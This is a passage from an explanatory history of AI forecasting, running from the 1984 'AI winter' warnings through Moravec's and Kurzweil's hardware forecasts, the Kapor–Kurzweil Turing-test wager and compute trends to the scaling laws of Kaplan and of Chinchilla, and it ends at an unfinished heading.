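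Slow computers may also explain part of what looked like a lack of ideas. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe programs that reasoned in small steps from basic facts about a subject instead of using an expert's ready-made rules. Researchers had built such programs, but on the computers of the day they usually ran too slowly for large practical problems.

### The 1984 warning of an "AI winter"

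More than 3,000 people attended the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's 1984 conference in Austin, Texas, up from about 800 at its first conference four years earlier. Two-thirds of those in Austin came from outside academia. One company said in its brochure that it had "built a better brain".

*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel there on what would happen if AI disappointed its new customers. The chairman, Drew McDermott of Yale (not the John McDermott who built R1), asked the audience to imagine the worst case five years later: the Pentagon's self-driving vehicles had failed, Japan's AI project had gone nowhere, every start-up had collapsed, and researchers were hurriedly renaming their projects because nobody would pay for AI. Some people called this an "AI winter". McDermott did not think this or even a milder version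 was likely, but he wanted the field to guard against it.

Schank was more worried, particularly about big companies. Many had set up AI groups whose members had little training in the subject. He expected that when those groups failed to deliver, company presidents would complain to senior people in the Defense Department, which paid for much of the research. He also admitted that he might not manage in fifty years what he had once expected to do in ten.

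John McDermott disagreed. He thought customers who expected too much would learn what the technology could do and keep using it, as long as some systems helped them. Ron Ohlander, who managed AI funding at the Pentagon's research agency, expected a shakeout among companies but thought government money would continue. An audience member from a large corporation said his group was already trying to drop the term "AI".

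Events were worse than Drew McDermott expected, though not as bad as his worst case. A timeline in *AI winter*, an online history, dates the collapse of the market for specialized AI computers to 1987. In 1988 the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative, the program behind the self-driving vehicles, canceled new spending on AI. But expert systems stayed in use, so John McDermott was partly right about customers. Ohlander correctly predicted the shakeout, but he was too confident about the money.

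### Japan's Fifth Generation and the Lisp machines

In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Johnson puts the cost at half a billion dollars. The government set a deadline for a goal that leading researchers said they could not date, and it started a large engineering project without waiting for the scientific breakthroughs that McCarthy thought had to come first. In response, American computer companies quickly formed a joint research organization, and Britain restored the AI funding it had cut after the Lighthill report.

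The project's engineers built experimental computers that carried out many steps of logical reasoning at once, but not the intelligent machines that the plan had promised. The project quietly dropped its original goals in the 1990s. Its deadline was a poor guide to when AI would arrive, but it led other governments to spend a lot of money, even though nobody knew how to meet it.

The specialized computers that failed in 1987 were mostly *Lisp machines*. McCarthy had invented Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers used, in the late 1950s. It was convenient for programmers but slow on ordinary computers, which had to do a lot of extra work to translate it into their own instructions. In 1973 programmers at MIT began designing a computer for Lisp, and in 1980 its inventors formed two rival companies to sell it. Xerox and Texas Instruments later sold Lisp machines as well.

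These companies were betting that AI would keep needing its own hardware. But ordinary computers kept getting faster and cheaper, and by 1984 customers could run simplified tools for building expert systems on desktop machines. The fall in prices that had made expert systems practical also removed much of the reason to buy special computers for them.

### Brooks on booms and busts

In *AI*, a March 1988 article in a trade magazine for manufacturing engineers, the MIT robotics researcher Rodney Brooks wrote that limited demonstrations repeatedly raise expectations that later prove too high. Factory robots had been useful, but less so than start-ups had promised. Expert systems had just entered their own bust. He thought they were "here to stay", but they failed when the world didn't match their rules.

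Brooks named neural networks as the next boom. They had been fashionable in the early 1960s, and people were again writing business plans for them, although the networks had rarely done anything outside a computer simulation. He accepted that neural networks would have more uses as computers got faster, but did not expect them to solve the world's problems.

Brooks also doubted that progress in AI depended on one great idea. He thought intelligence was a large collection of simpler processes, which researchers would have to work out one by one, with useful products along the way. Unlike McCarthy's view, Brooks's allows for forecasts that extrapolate from past trends.

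When Brooks republished the essay in 2025, he reconsidered two predictions that he had used as examples of excess. In 1949 Edmund Berkeley, a writer on computers, had imagined machines that would work as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists. Brooks wrote that the first two now existed. The second prediction, which he had attributed to a Stanford professor, Bernard Widrow, in 1962, was that people would soon talk to neural networks in English instead of writing programs. That had largely come true as well, although Brooks admitted that he had overstated Widrow's original claim.

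Brooks still thought Berkeley's and Widrow's predictions had been unjustified when they made them. Widrow planned a machine with about 1,500 adjustable numbers, and today's language models have more than a billion times as many. Those models also took thousands of researchers decades to develop. Berkeley and Widrow were right about what machines would eventually do, but they had no good way of knowing when.

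## 1976–2011: Dates worked out from computer hardware

Hans Moravec thought a forecaster could work out when AI would become practical from the price of computers. The method is to estimate how much computing a brain does, find out what that much costs, and project the fall in prices to the date when an ordinary buyer can afford it.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec traces this view to his work as a student in the early 1970s, when he was writing programs that judged distance from pairs of pictures. The laboratory's PDP-10 mainframe was hopelessly slow even at that. His advisor, John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theory.

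### From an eye to a brain

Moravec gave an early version of the calculation in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976):

1. The human visual system applies about 1,000 simple operations, such as finding edges, to each image of a million points, and it handles ten images a second. That makes 10,000 whole-image operations a second.
2. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds over one such operation, so matching human vision would take 1.6 million PDP-10s.
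3. Not every operation has to cover the whole picture, so the requirement falls to about 100,000 PDP-10s.

Moravec estimated the computing power of the whole brain by multiplying 40 billion neurons by 1,000 changes of state a second, which he equated to roughly a million PDP-10s. A small computer not much weaker than a PDP-10 cost about $1,000 in bulk, so a million of them would cost $1 billion. He expected prices to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, which would reduce the total to $1 million by 1986.

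In his own price history, prices fell only tenfold every five years. He assumed a faster fall because he expected a boom in cheap processors. Without that boom, the same machine would have cost $10 million in 1986.

He later started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it better than the rest of the brain. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) has the most complete version:

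1. The retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

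| Moravec's text | Operations per second to match a brain | Price of the machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 essay | 1 trillion | $1 million | 1986 |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10 trillion | $10,000 | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 article | 100 trillion | $1,000 | 2020s |

Moravec's predicted date moved about 40 years later, but his goal changed too. In 1976 he wanted a million operations a second per dollar, and in 1998 he wanted 100 billion. He had stopped expecting a government to pay for a giant AI computer, and he saw no reason for anyone to spend $20 million imitating one person when real people cost so much less.

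The third step is the weakest. In the 1980s Moravec scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons. In 1998 he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger, and his estimate rose tenfold. As a check, he pointed out that Deep Blue had about one-thirtieth of the computing power he estimated for a brain when it beat Garry Kasparov at chess, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply one-thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. But nobody had measured that share, and Moravec chose the fraction that matched his estimate.

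In *Rise of the Robots* he wrote that computers of this power would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, at least twenty years after he expected the hardware to be affordable.

### A brain estimate that is off by a factor of 100

Anyone can redo the 1998 calculation with a different brain. Computers for AI research ran at about 500 MIPS that year, so Moravec's brain required 200,000 times as much. The wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings:

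*t* = *T* × log<sub>2</sub>(200,000) = *T* × 17.6

Moravec mentions three doubling times: two years in the decades after the war, 18 months in the 1980s, and 12 months in the late 1990s. Counting from 1998, they give these dates:

| Computing needed to match a brain | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million MIPS | 2009 | 2014 | 2020 |
| 100 million MIPS (Moravec) | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
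| 10 billion MIPS | 2022 | 2034 | 2047 |

Changing the brain estimate by a factor of 100 adds or removes 6.6 doublings, which moves the date by seven years if the doubling time is 12 months and by 13 years if it is 24 months. Changing the doubling time from 12 to 24 months has a larger effect, moving the date by almost 18 years with Moravec's own brain estimate. Critics usually attacked the comparison with the brain, which is shaky, but the date depended more on the growth rate.

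### The computers that people built

In 2004 Virginia Tech had a machine made of 1,100 Macintoshes that could do more than 10 trillion operations a second and cost about $6 million. That is about $600,000 for a trillion operations a second, which met Moravec's 1976 target 18 years after the date he gave.

The 1998 forecast also looked likely to be late at first. The Foresight Institute quotes a later estimate by Moravec that personal computers in 2008 just about matched a brain weighing a tenth of a gram. By his conversion, that is about 6,700 MIPS, only 13 times the 1998 figure, so computing power had doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a $1,000 computer would have matched the human brain around 2045.

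Then AI researchers moved to graphics chips, which do thousands of simple calculations at once. Nvidia rates its RTX 4090, a graphics card released in 2022 at $1,599, at about 83 trillion operations a second, and at well over 100 trillion with the less precise numbers that AI programs often use. Moravec's date was therefore about right, although the card was designed for video games and has to be installed in a computer.

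Moravec was much further off about training. He imagined robots that learned at the factory on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as their own brains. A computer that powerful would need about 160 years to perform the 5×10<sup>26</sup> operations used to train Grok 4.

Hardware engineers, by contrast, had been too pessimistic. According to Moravec, experienced engineers warned in the mid-1970s, when the smallest parts of chips measured about 3 micrometers, that chips were close to their limits. Similar articles appeared in 1996, at about a tenth of a micrometer. He thought factory engineers were so busy perfecting the current process that they hardly noticed its replacements in the research laboratories.

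### Replies from the programmers

McCarthy answered Moravec's 1976 essay within weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times what Moravec had asked for. He also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if somebody programmed them well enough.

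Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and only needed faster machines. McCarthy called this "simply false" and proposed a test. If such a solution existed, Moravec could demonstrate it on a slow computer, which can run any program that a fast one can, given enough memory and time. By Moravec's own figures, the laboratory's computer should be able to process one image completely in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, and a newer model could do it in about nine hours.

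This is a good objection to the claim that researchers already had the methods. It is weaker against the same essay's argument that people find methods by trying them, because a researcher who waits two days for each picture can test very few ideas in a year. McCarthy partly conceded the point, writing that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

Moravec developed that argument in 1998. Computers became about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS because laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. He thought the field had therefore made little progress in those thirty years. Programs that read printed text became good when common computers reached 10 MIPS, and programs that could learn unfamiliar typefaces followed once common computers passed 100 MIPS. Many veteran AI researchers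 still scoffed at his dates and said a few centuries was more believable.

### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Ray Kurzweil made the method famous in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Before he became the best-known futurist of his time, he had founded companies that built speech recognition software and reading machines for blind people.

His brain estimate, as he gives it in Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002), multiplies three numbers:

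100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 operations a second = 2×10<sup>16</sup> operations a second

That is 200 times Moravec's figure, and the 2005 book used a rounder 10<sup>16</sup>. Yet Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by about 2020, earlier than Moravec expected one to reach his smaller figure. Kurzweil believed the growth rate was itself increasing. When one computing technology reached its limits, as vacuum tubes had, he expected another to replace it and improve faster.

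Supercomputers passed 2×10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second in 2013, but $1,000 of computer hardware in 2020 was still hundreds of times slower than that. The steady acceleration Kurzweil had assumed did not happen.

Kurzweil's date of 2029 leaves about a decade after the hardware arrives to develop the software, which he considered the harder problem. He expected scientists to get the software by copying the brain. Scanners the size of blood cells would travel through its capillaries and record its connections, and engineers would rebuild each region as a program. The machine would then learn by reading. Kurzweil told РИА Новости, in *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), that after he first gave this date in 1999, experts at a Stanford conference agreed that his prediction would come true but expected it to take 100 years instead of 30.

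His other famous date, 2045, is for the *singularity*, a change so fast and deep that nobody beforehand can picture life after it. The 2005 book reaches it like this:

1. Ten billion people at 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second each make 10<sup>26</sup> for all of humanity.
2. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10<sup>26</sup> operations a second.
3. If the world spends $1 trillion a year on computers, it will add 10<sup>35</sup> a year, a billion times the total for humanity.

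In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts asks why the singularity should wait for a factor of a billion, when the much smaller factors of the 2030s should already be disruptive. It also points out that Kurzweil counts only the computers made in one year, although his conclusion concerns all the computers in use. His argument doesn't explain the threshold, so the date is less precise than the arithmetic makes it look. Kurzweil kept both 2029 and 2045 in his 2024 book, according to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*.

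### How Kurzweil's predictions scored

Kurzweil puts his accuracy at 86%. The figure matches his 2010 self-assessment, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, in which he rated 127 of 147 predictions for 2009 correct or essentially correct.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to judge 172 statements about 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book. They rated a little over 40% true or weakly true, about half the share Kurzweil himself had rated correct. When Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019, volunteers judged more than half plainly false.

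The two counts don't cover exactly the same statements, and many of the predictions are vague enough for honest people to disagree about whether they came true. But a forecaster who grades himself can resolve every doubtful case in his own favor, so the volunteers' scores deserve more weight. Many of the failed predictions were about whether people would adopt a technology. For example, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer. Speech recognition software was on sale by then, but people still typed most of their text.

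Armstrong and two colleagues also used the book as a case study in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They found that experts' dates for AI were generally unreliable and that explicit models did better than expert judgment. This counts somewhat in favor of Moravec and Kurzweil, because readers can check their calculations and see which number was wrong.

### The wager with Mitchell Kapor

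In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. The winner chooses a charity to receive the $20,000 stake.

Turing left many details open, so the two men wrote their own in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, 24 hours of interviews in all. The computer has to meet two conditions:

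- at least two of the three judges take it for a human;
- when the judges rank all four candidates from least to most human, its median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the people.

Kurzweil and Kapor, or their representatives, sit on the committee that picks the judges, along with a third member who holds a middle position. The computer is allowed to invent a life story. If it passes before the end of 2029, Kurzweil wins.

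Kapor argued that people learn mostly from experience and never write most of that knowledge down. He thought a computer that had read every book would still lack a body, senses and feelings, so a clever judge could expose it by asking about them. He granted that a machine might get a perfect score on a college entrance exam or win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, since those depend on recalling facts. Kurzweil relied on the hardware trend and on copying the brain, and thought a machine would need human-level intelligence, not just a collection of tricks, to pass a well-designed test.

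Both men were partly wrong. Today's language models came from training on huge amounts of text, without brain scans. Kapor had expected text to fail as a source. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways to spot the machine, probably because people have written so much about subjects such as love and the weather. An experiment with rock climbers, however, supports Kapor. A model knew the facts and slang of climbing but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

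In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a shy young person who used slang, and 36% of the time without that persona. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in a second experiment, which ran for 15 minutes with the newer GPT-5, judges chose the model over the real person 59% of the time.

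Longer games have produced opposite results. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, set no time limit, and only one of 37 judges mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, also set no limit but tested a much newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, in Finnish. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the machine and three were undecided, which is no better than guessing. Judges who went by writing style did worse than chance, because they assumed that colloquial Finnish came from a person.

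Different models probably explain much of the difference in results, though the experiments' designs also differed. None of these experiments comes close to the wager's conditions. The Finnish games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but the typical judge asked only about five questions. The wager's two hours of continuous conversation allow far more questions, and a committee that includes Kapor can choose judges who know what to try. In Jones and Bergen's games, the most accurate judges typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions.

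The bet is still open in 2026. Kurzweil has been careful about claiming it. When the organizers of a 2014 contest announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy had passed the Turing test, he dismissed the news as premature, according to Business Insider. The recent experiments make his side more likely to win. In late 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance at 85% on a question that Barnett (2020) opened, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

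### The 2008 poll and the complexity brake

In June 2008 the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* asked a small group of technologists and scientists whether and when a singularity would come. Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder whose observation about chips (Moore's law) underlies much of this forecasting, called himself a skeptic and did not expect one for a long time, if ever. Jeff Hawkins, the PalmPilot designer turned brain researcher, expected intelligent machines but no runaway growth, because exponential growth also uses up resources exponentially. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw no reason to believe in a coming singularity.

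The editors chose whom to ask, so the answers cannot show what engineers in general believed. They also asked about a singularity rather than practical AI.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the fullest case against Kurzweil's dates in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an October 2011 essay in *Technology Review*. They argued as follows:

1. Faster hardware is not enough. A singularity by 2045 also needs software as capable as the mind.
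2. To write it, people must first understand in detail how the brain produces thought, or find some other route to general intelligence.
3. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more special cases and new theories they need. Allen and Greaves called this the *complexity brake*.
4. Understanding of the mind therefore does not speed up the way chips do, and the date depends on breakthroughs that nobody can schedule.

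On other routes, they observed that AI programs still worked only in narrow areas and failed abruptly outside them. They expected people to still be wondering about the singularity at the end of the century.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that month. He answered the charge that nobody can schedule discoveries by arguing that the behavior of a gas is predictable even though the path of a single molecule is not. He answered the complexity brake by arguing that the brain's design cannot be as complicated as it looks, because the genome that specifies it is small. In 2002 he had estimated that the genome holds 23 million bytes of useful information, less than a word processor does. He concluded that the brain must repeat a few patterns many times.

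The point about the genome is weaker than it sounds, because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand, and a genome works only inside a living cell and depends heavily on its chemistry. The gas analogy also fails if progress depends on one large missing idea. But Allen and Greaves overestimated how much engineers needed to understand. Language models became useful for a wide range of tasks while scientists still knew little about how the brain, or even the models, worked.

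### Shane Legg's 2028

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, added a second trend to the hardware argument. After reading Kurzweil around 2000, he reasoned that the world's data was growing exponentially along with computing power. Learning methods that could use both would become more valuable, so researchers would have a strong reason to find them. His argument doesn't depend on a map of the brain, and it describes what happened later better than Kurzweil's plan does.

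In a 2011 interview, Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. It had not arrived by 2018, as he had thought likely. In October 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still gave it a 50% chance by 2028. He repeated the date in December 2025 for what he calls "minimal AGI", an AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. Legg's median has stayed at 2028 since 2011, unlike I. J. Good's predicted date, which had moved two years later for every year that passed.

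## 2001–2022: Data and compute are measured

In 2001 two Microsoft researchers wanted to build a better grammar checker. They could refine existing learning methods, invent new ones, or train an existing method on far more text. Hundreds of billions of words were online, but most researchers still trained and compared their programs on a million words or fewer.

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) trained four learning programs on up to a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for the same task. The task was a small one. The programs had to pick the right word from a set that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than", using only the words around it. Well-edited text already contains the right answer, so nobody had to label examples by hand.

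All four programs were still improving at a billion words, and the least accurate program trained on a billion words beat the most accurate one trained on a million. One of the four looked only at the word before and the word after. In one comparison, a thousand times more text cut errors on "then" and "than" from 3.8% to 1.2%, and errors on "among" and "between" from 18% to 10%. Each further improvement of the same size took about ten times as much text.

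It mattered a lot that the correct answers came free with the text. When Banko and Brill let programs label new text instead, accuracy on "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2%, but fell to 95.9% as more of this text was added. They suggested that the field spend less effort comparing methods and more collecting labeled examples, but few tasks have a billion labeled examples available for free.

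Eight years later three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), turned this into general advice in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They noted that even an incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages, and suspected that language would never have an elegant theory like those in physics. They recommended learning from huge collections of text instead, and thought that simple memorization worked well when there was enough text. They attributed the faster progress in translation and speech recognition than in some easier tasks to the millions of worked examples that exist because people already translate documents and transcribe speech for their own purposes. A forecaster could get a rough idea of where practical AI will come first by looking for jobs that leave a record of both the problem and the answer.

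### ImageNet and AlexNet

Pictures on the web rarely come with reliable labels, so Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher, and her colleagues paid tens of thousands of online workers to check what each picture showed. They released the first version of the collection, ImageNet, in 2009. From 2010 they ran a yearly contest in which programs learned from 1.2 million pictures and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories.

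In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a neural network. A program made an error if the right category for a picture was not among its five best guesses. AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Most vision researchers switched to neural networks within a few years.

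The parts already existed. The type of network dated from 1989. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that researchers had proposed training such programs on graphics chips by 2005 and had built networks about as deep by 2010. The Toronto team showed that these parts worked extremely well together at a larger size, which took skill and some new tricks but no new theory of vision. The result still surprised most specialists, so people could not tell from the existence of the parts when somebody would combine them successfully.

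### Did advances follow datasets?

The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross proposed a more general pattern in a 2016 essay for the website Edge, which beSpacific reposted. He argued that datasets, rather than algorithms, might be the main limit on progress toward human-level AI. For six well-known advances, he compared the age of the main algorithm with the age of the main dataset:

| Advance | Algorithm and its age | Dataset and its age |
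|---|---|---|
| 1994: human-level speech recognition | hidden Markov model, 10 years | recordings of newspaper articles and other texts, 3 years |
| 1997: Deep Blue beats Kasparov | NegaScout search, 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 years |
| 2005: Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | statistical translation, 17 years | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text, under 1 year |
| 2011: IBM's Watson wins *Jeopardy!* | mixture of experts, 20 years | 8.6 million documents, 1 year |
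| 2014: near-human image classification | convolutional network, 25 years | ImageNet, 4 years |
| 2015: human-level play on 29 Atari games | Q-learning, 23 years | a collection of over 50 games, 2 years |

The algorithms were on average 18 years old and the datasets less than three.

Wissner-Gross picked only six cases, all of them successes, so the list leaves out any dataset that researchers had for decades without a breakthrough. He also traced each algorithm to its earliest ancestor but often dated a dataset by its newest version. Watson's documents came largely from Wikipedia, which began in 2001. Using that date instead of the 2010 update makes Watson's data ten years old and raises the average lag from 2.7 years to 4.2. Google gathered its translation data specifically for the project, which guarantees a lag near zero.

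He also left out compute. Deep Blue won with chips that IBM had just redesigned, and it depended much more on searching positions than on its library of old games. AlexNet ran on graphics cards that were about two years old. A third column for hardware might show lags as short as those for data. The table would then not show whether data or compute had limited progress.

The ages of the algorithms are harder to dismiss, since even the youngest was ten years old. They suggest that the central idea behind an advance often exists long before the advance becomes practical. But someone in 1990 could not have known which of the many ideas published by then would matter, or how long each would take.

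### The first estimates of compute growth

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez measured the missing ingredient in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). They estimated how many operations researchers had used to train 15 well-known systems. When a team had not published enough detail to count operations directly, they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of the chips' capacity that the program probably used. For AlexNet, which trained on two chips for five to six days:

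2 × (1.58 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second) × 475,200 seconds × 0.33 = 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP

Counting the operations in the network gave almost the same answer. The estimates were meant to be accurate within a factor of two or three for most systems.

OpenAI found that compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. AlphaGo Zero, a program from late 2017 that learned the board game Go by playing itself, took 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. In a later addition, OpenAI extended the data back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012, and that the booms and winters in AI funding had hardly affected that rate.

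Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows more than tenfold a year. In 2018 the hardware for the largest training runs cost several million dollars, and the world spent about $1 trillion a year on all hardware. At constant prices, spending on a single run would have risen from $5 million to $5 trillion in six years. Falling prices could delay that only briefly. Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) argued that the trend would soon become unaffordable. Amodei and Hernandez thought it might last several more years, but warned that past growth was not enough to establish how long.

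Growth in training compute slowed almost at once. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If growth had continued at the earlier rate, it would have needed more than 500 times as much.

Sevilla and colleagues then repeated the exercise with 123 systems. They found that compute doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months from 2010 to 2022. When they restricted their data to the years that Amodei and Hernandez had covered, they got 3.7 months, so the earlier measurement was about right for its period. That period happened to end with a few game-playing programs that used extremely large amounts of compute. If the trend is extended for five years, compute grows about 200,000-fold with a doubling time of 3.4 months, but about 1,500-fold with a doubling time of 5.7 months.

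The revision has weak points too. Sevilla and colleagues fit a separate trend to the most compute-intensive systems since 2015, with a doubling time of about ten months. They first picked those systems by eye, then chose a statistical threshold to match, and they say they are not confident in the distinction.

### Sutton's "Bitter Lesson"

In March 2019 Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, published a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson". He argued as follows:

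1. Researchers like to build what they know about a subject into their programs.
2. This helps in the short run, and they find it satisfying.
3. Built-in knowledge does not improve as computers get cheaper, and it often gets in the way of methods that do.
4. General methods that can use more compute, mainly search and learning, therefore win in the end by a wide margin.

Sutton's examples began with chess, where Deep Blue's massive search beat programs with more chess knowledge. The same happened in Go two decades later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that contained facts about words and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes. Minsky and Schank had complained in 1984 that expert systems were old techniques on cheaper computers. Sutton thought AI normally advanced in a similar way.

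If Sutton is right, engineers can build machines that see and reason without first understanding how people do it, which removes a common reason for expecting a long wait. But somebody still has to invent the general methods, and some of those inventions took little compute. By OpenAI's figures, the 2017 experiments that introduced the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, used about 16 times as much compute as AlexNet but roughly a twenty-thousandth as much as AlphaGo Zero. More compute did not produce the transformer by itself, though it later made the idea far more valuable.

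Rodney Brooks replied within a week that people had put plenty of their own knowledge into these supposedly general systems. For example, designers build image networks to recognize a cat equally well anywhere in a picture because they already know that position doesn't matter. Brooks also doubted that computers would keep getting cheaper at the old rate. He and Sutton mostly disagreed about how much credit the human design deserves. Neither essay gives any dates, and Sutton's conclusion is about the long run, which may be longer than a company can wait for a working product.

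### Formulas for prediction error

Sutton's essay argued from history. Within a year, researchers had formulas that predicted performance from the amount of compute used in training, at least for language models.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Researchers measure its error, or *loss*, by averaging −ln *p* over a lot of text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 13.5% would have a loss of 2. Perfect prediction would make the loss zero, but nobody can predict text perfectly because writers have choices.

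Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of very different sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They found that the loss fell smoothly along a curve as models grew:

*L* = (8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> / *N*)<sup>0.076</sup>

Here *L* is the loss and *N* the number of parameters, provided the model has enough data and training. Doubling *N* multiplies the loss by 2<sup>−0.076</sup>, or about 0.95, a reduction of 5%. They found similar curves for data and for compute. A tenfold increase in compute reduced the loss by about 11%. The shape of the network made little difference.

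The returns diminish predictably, so a laboratory could estimate the loss of a large model from the losses of smaller ones. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended training a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text.

That advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training text should grow at the same rate. Kaplan and colleagues had relied on losses from partway through long training runs, which made shorter training look worse than it was, and most of their models were very small. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula:

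*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

- *L* is the loss;
- *E* is the part that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable;
- *N* is the number of parameters;
- *D* is the number of tokens in training;
- *A* and α (alpha) set how much error comes from having too small a model, and how fast it shrinks as the model grows;
- *B* and β (beta) do the same for having too little training text.

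DeepMind's researchers tested their advice by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on more than four times as much text, and it beat Gopher on most tests.

However, the constants in the formula were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the training results from the colors of the dots in a published chart and found that the formula did not fit them well. Hoffmann and colleagues had also reported margins of error so small that justifying them would have required about 600,000 training runs. A lead author confirmed that the fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. Rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the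 error.

With the corrected constants, the formula is:

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*<sup>0.3478</sup> + 2085.43/*D*<sup>0.3658</sup>

For the two models, it gives:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, *N* | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens, *D* | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
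| Total loss | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

Chinchilla's smaller size hurts its performance a little, but the extra text helps more. With the faulty published constants, the formula also ranks Chinchilla first, but it implies that the best model for Gopher's budget would have had 40 billion parameters. With the corrected constants, the best size is about 72 billion, almost exactly what Hoffmann and colleagues had chosen by their other methods and used for Chinchilla.

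The rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter held up when researchers rechecked it. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the published parameter counts differed by up to 15% from those a standard formula gives, but the ratio stayed near 20 whichever counts they used. Other researchers have since found formulas that fit better. On one large set of training runs, the formula in *Skaling* (2026) roughly halved the error for models inside the range it was fitted to. Forecasters care most about models outside that range, and for the farthest of those the new formula did about as well as the old one.

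### Why lower error does not mean more useful

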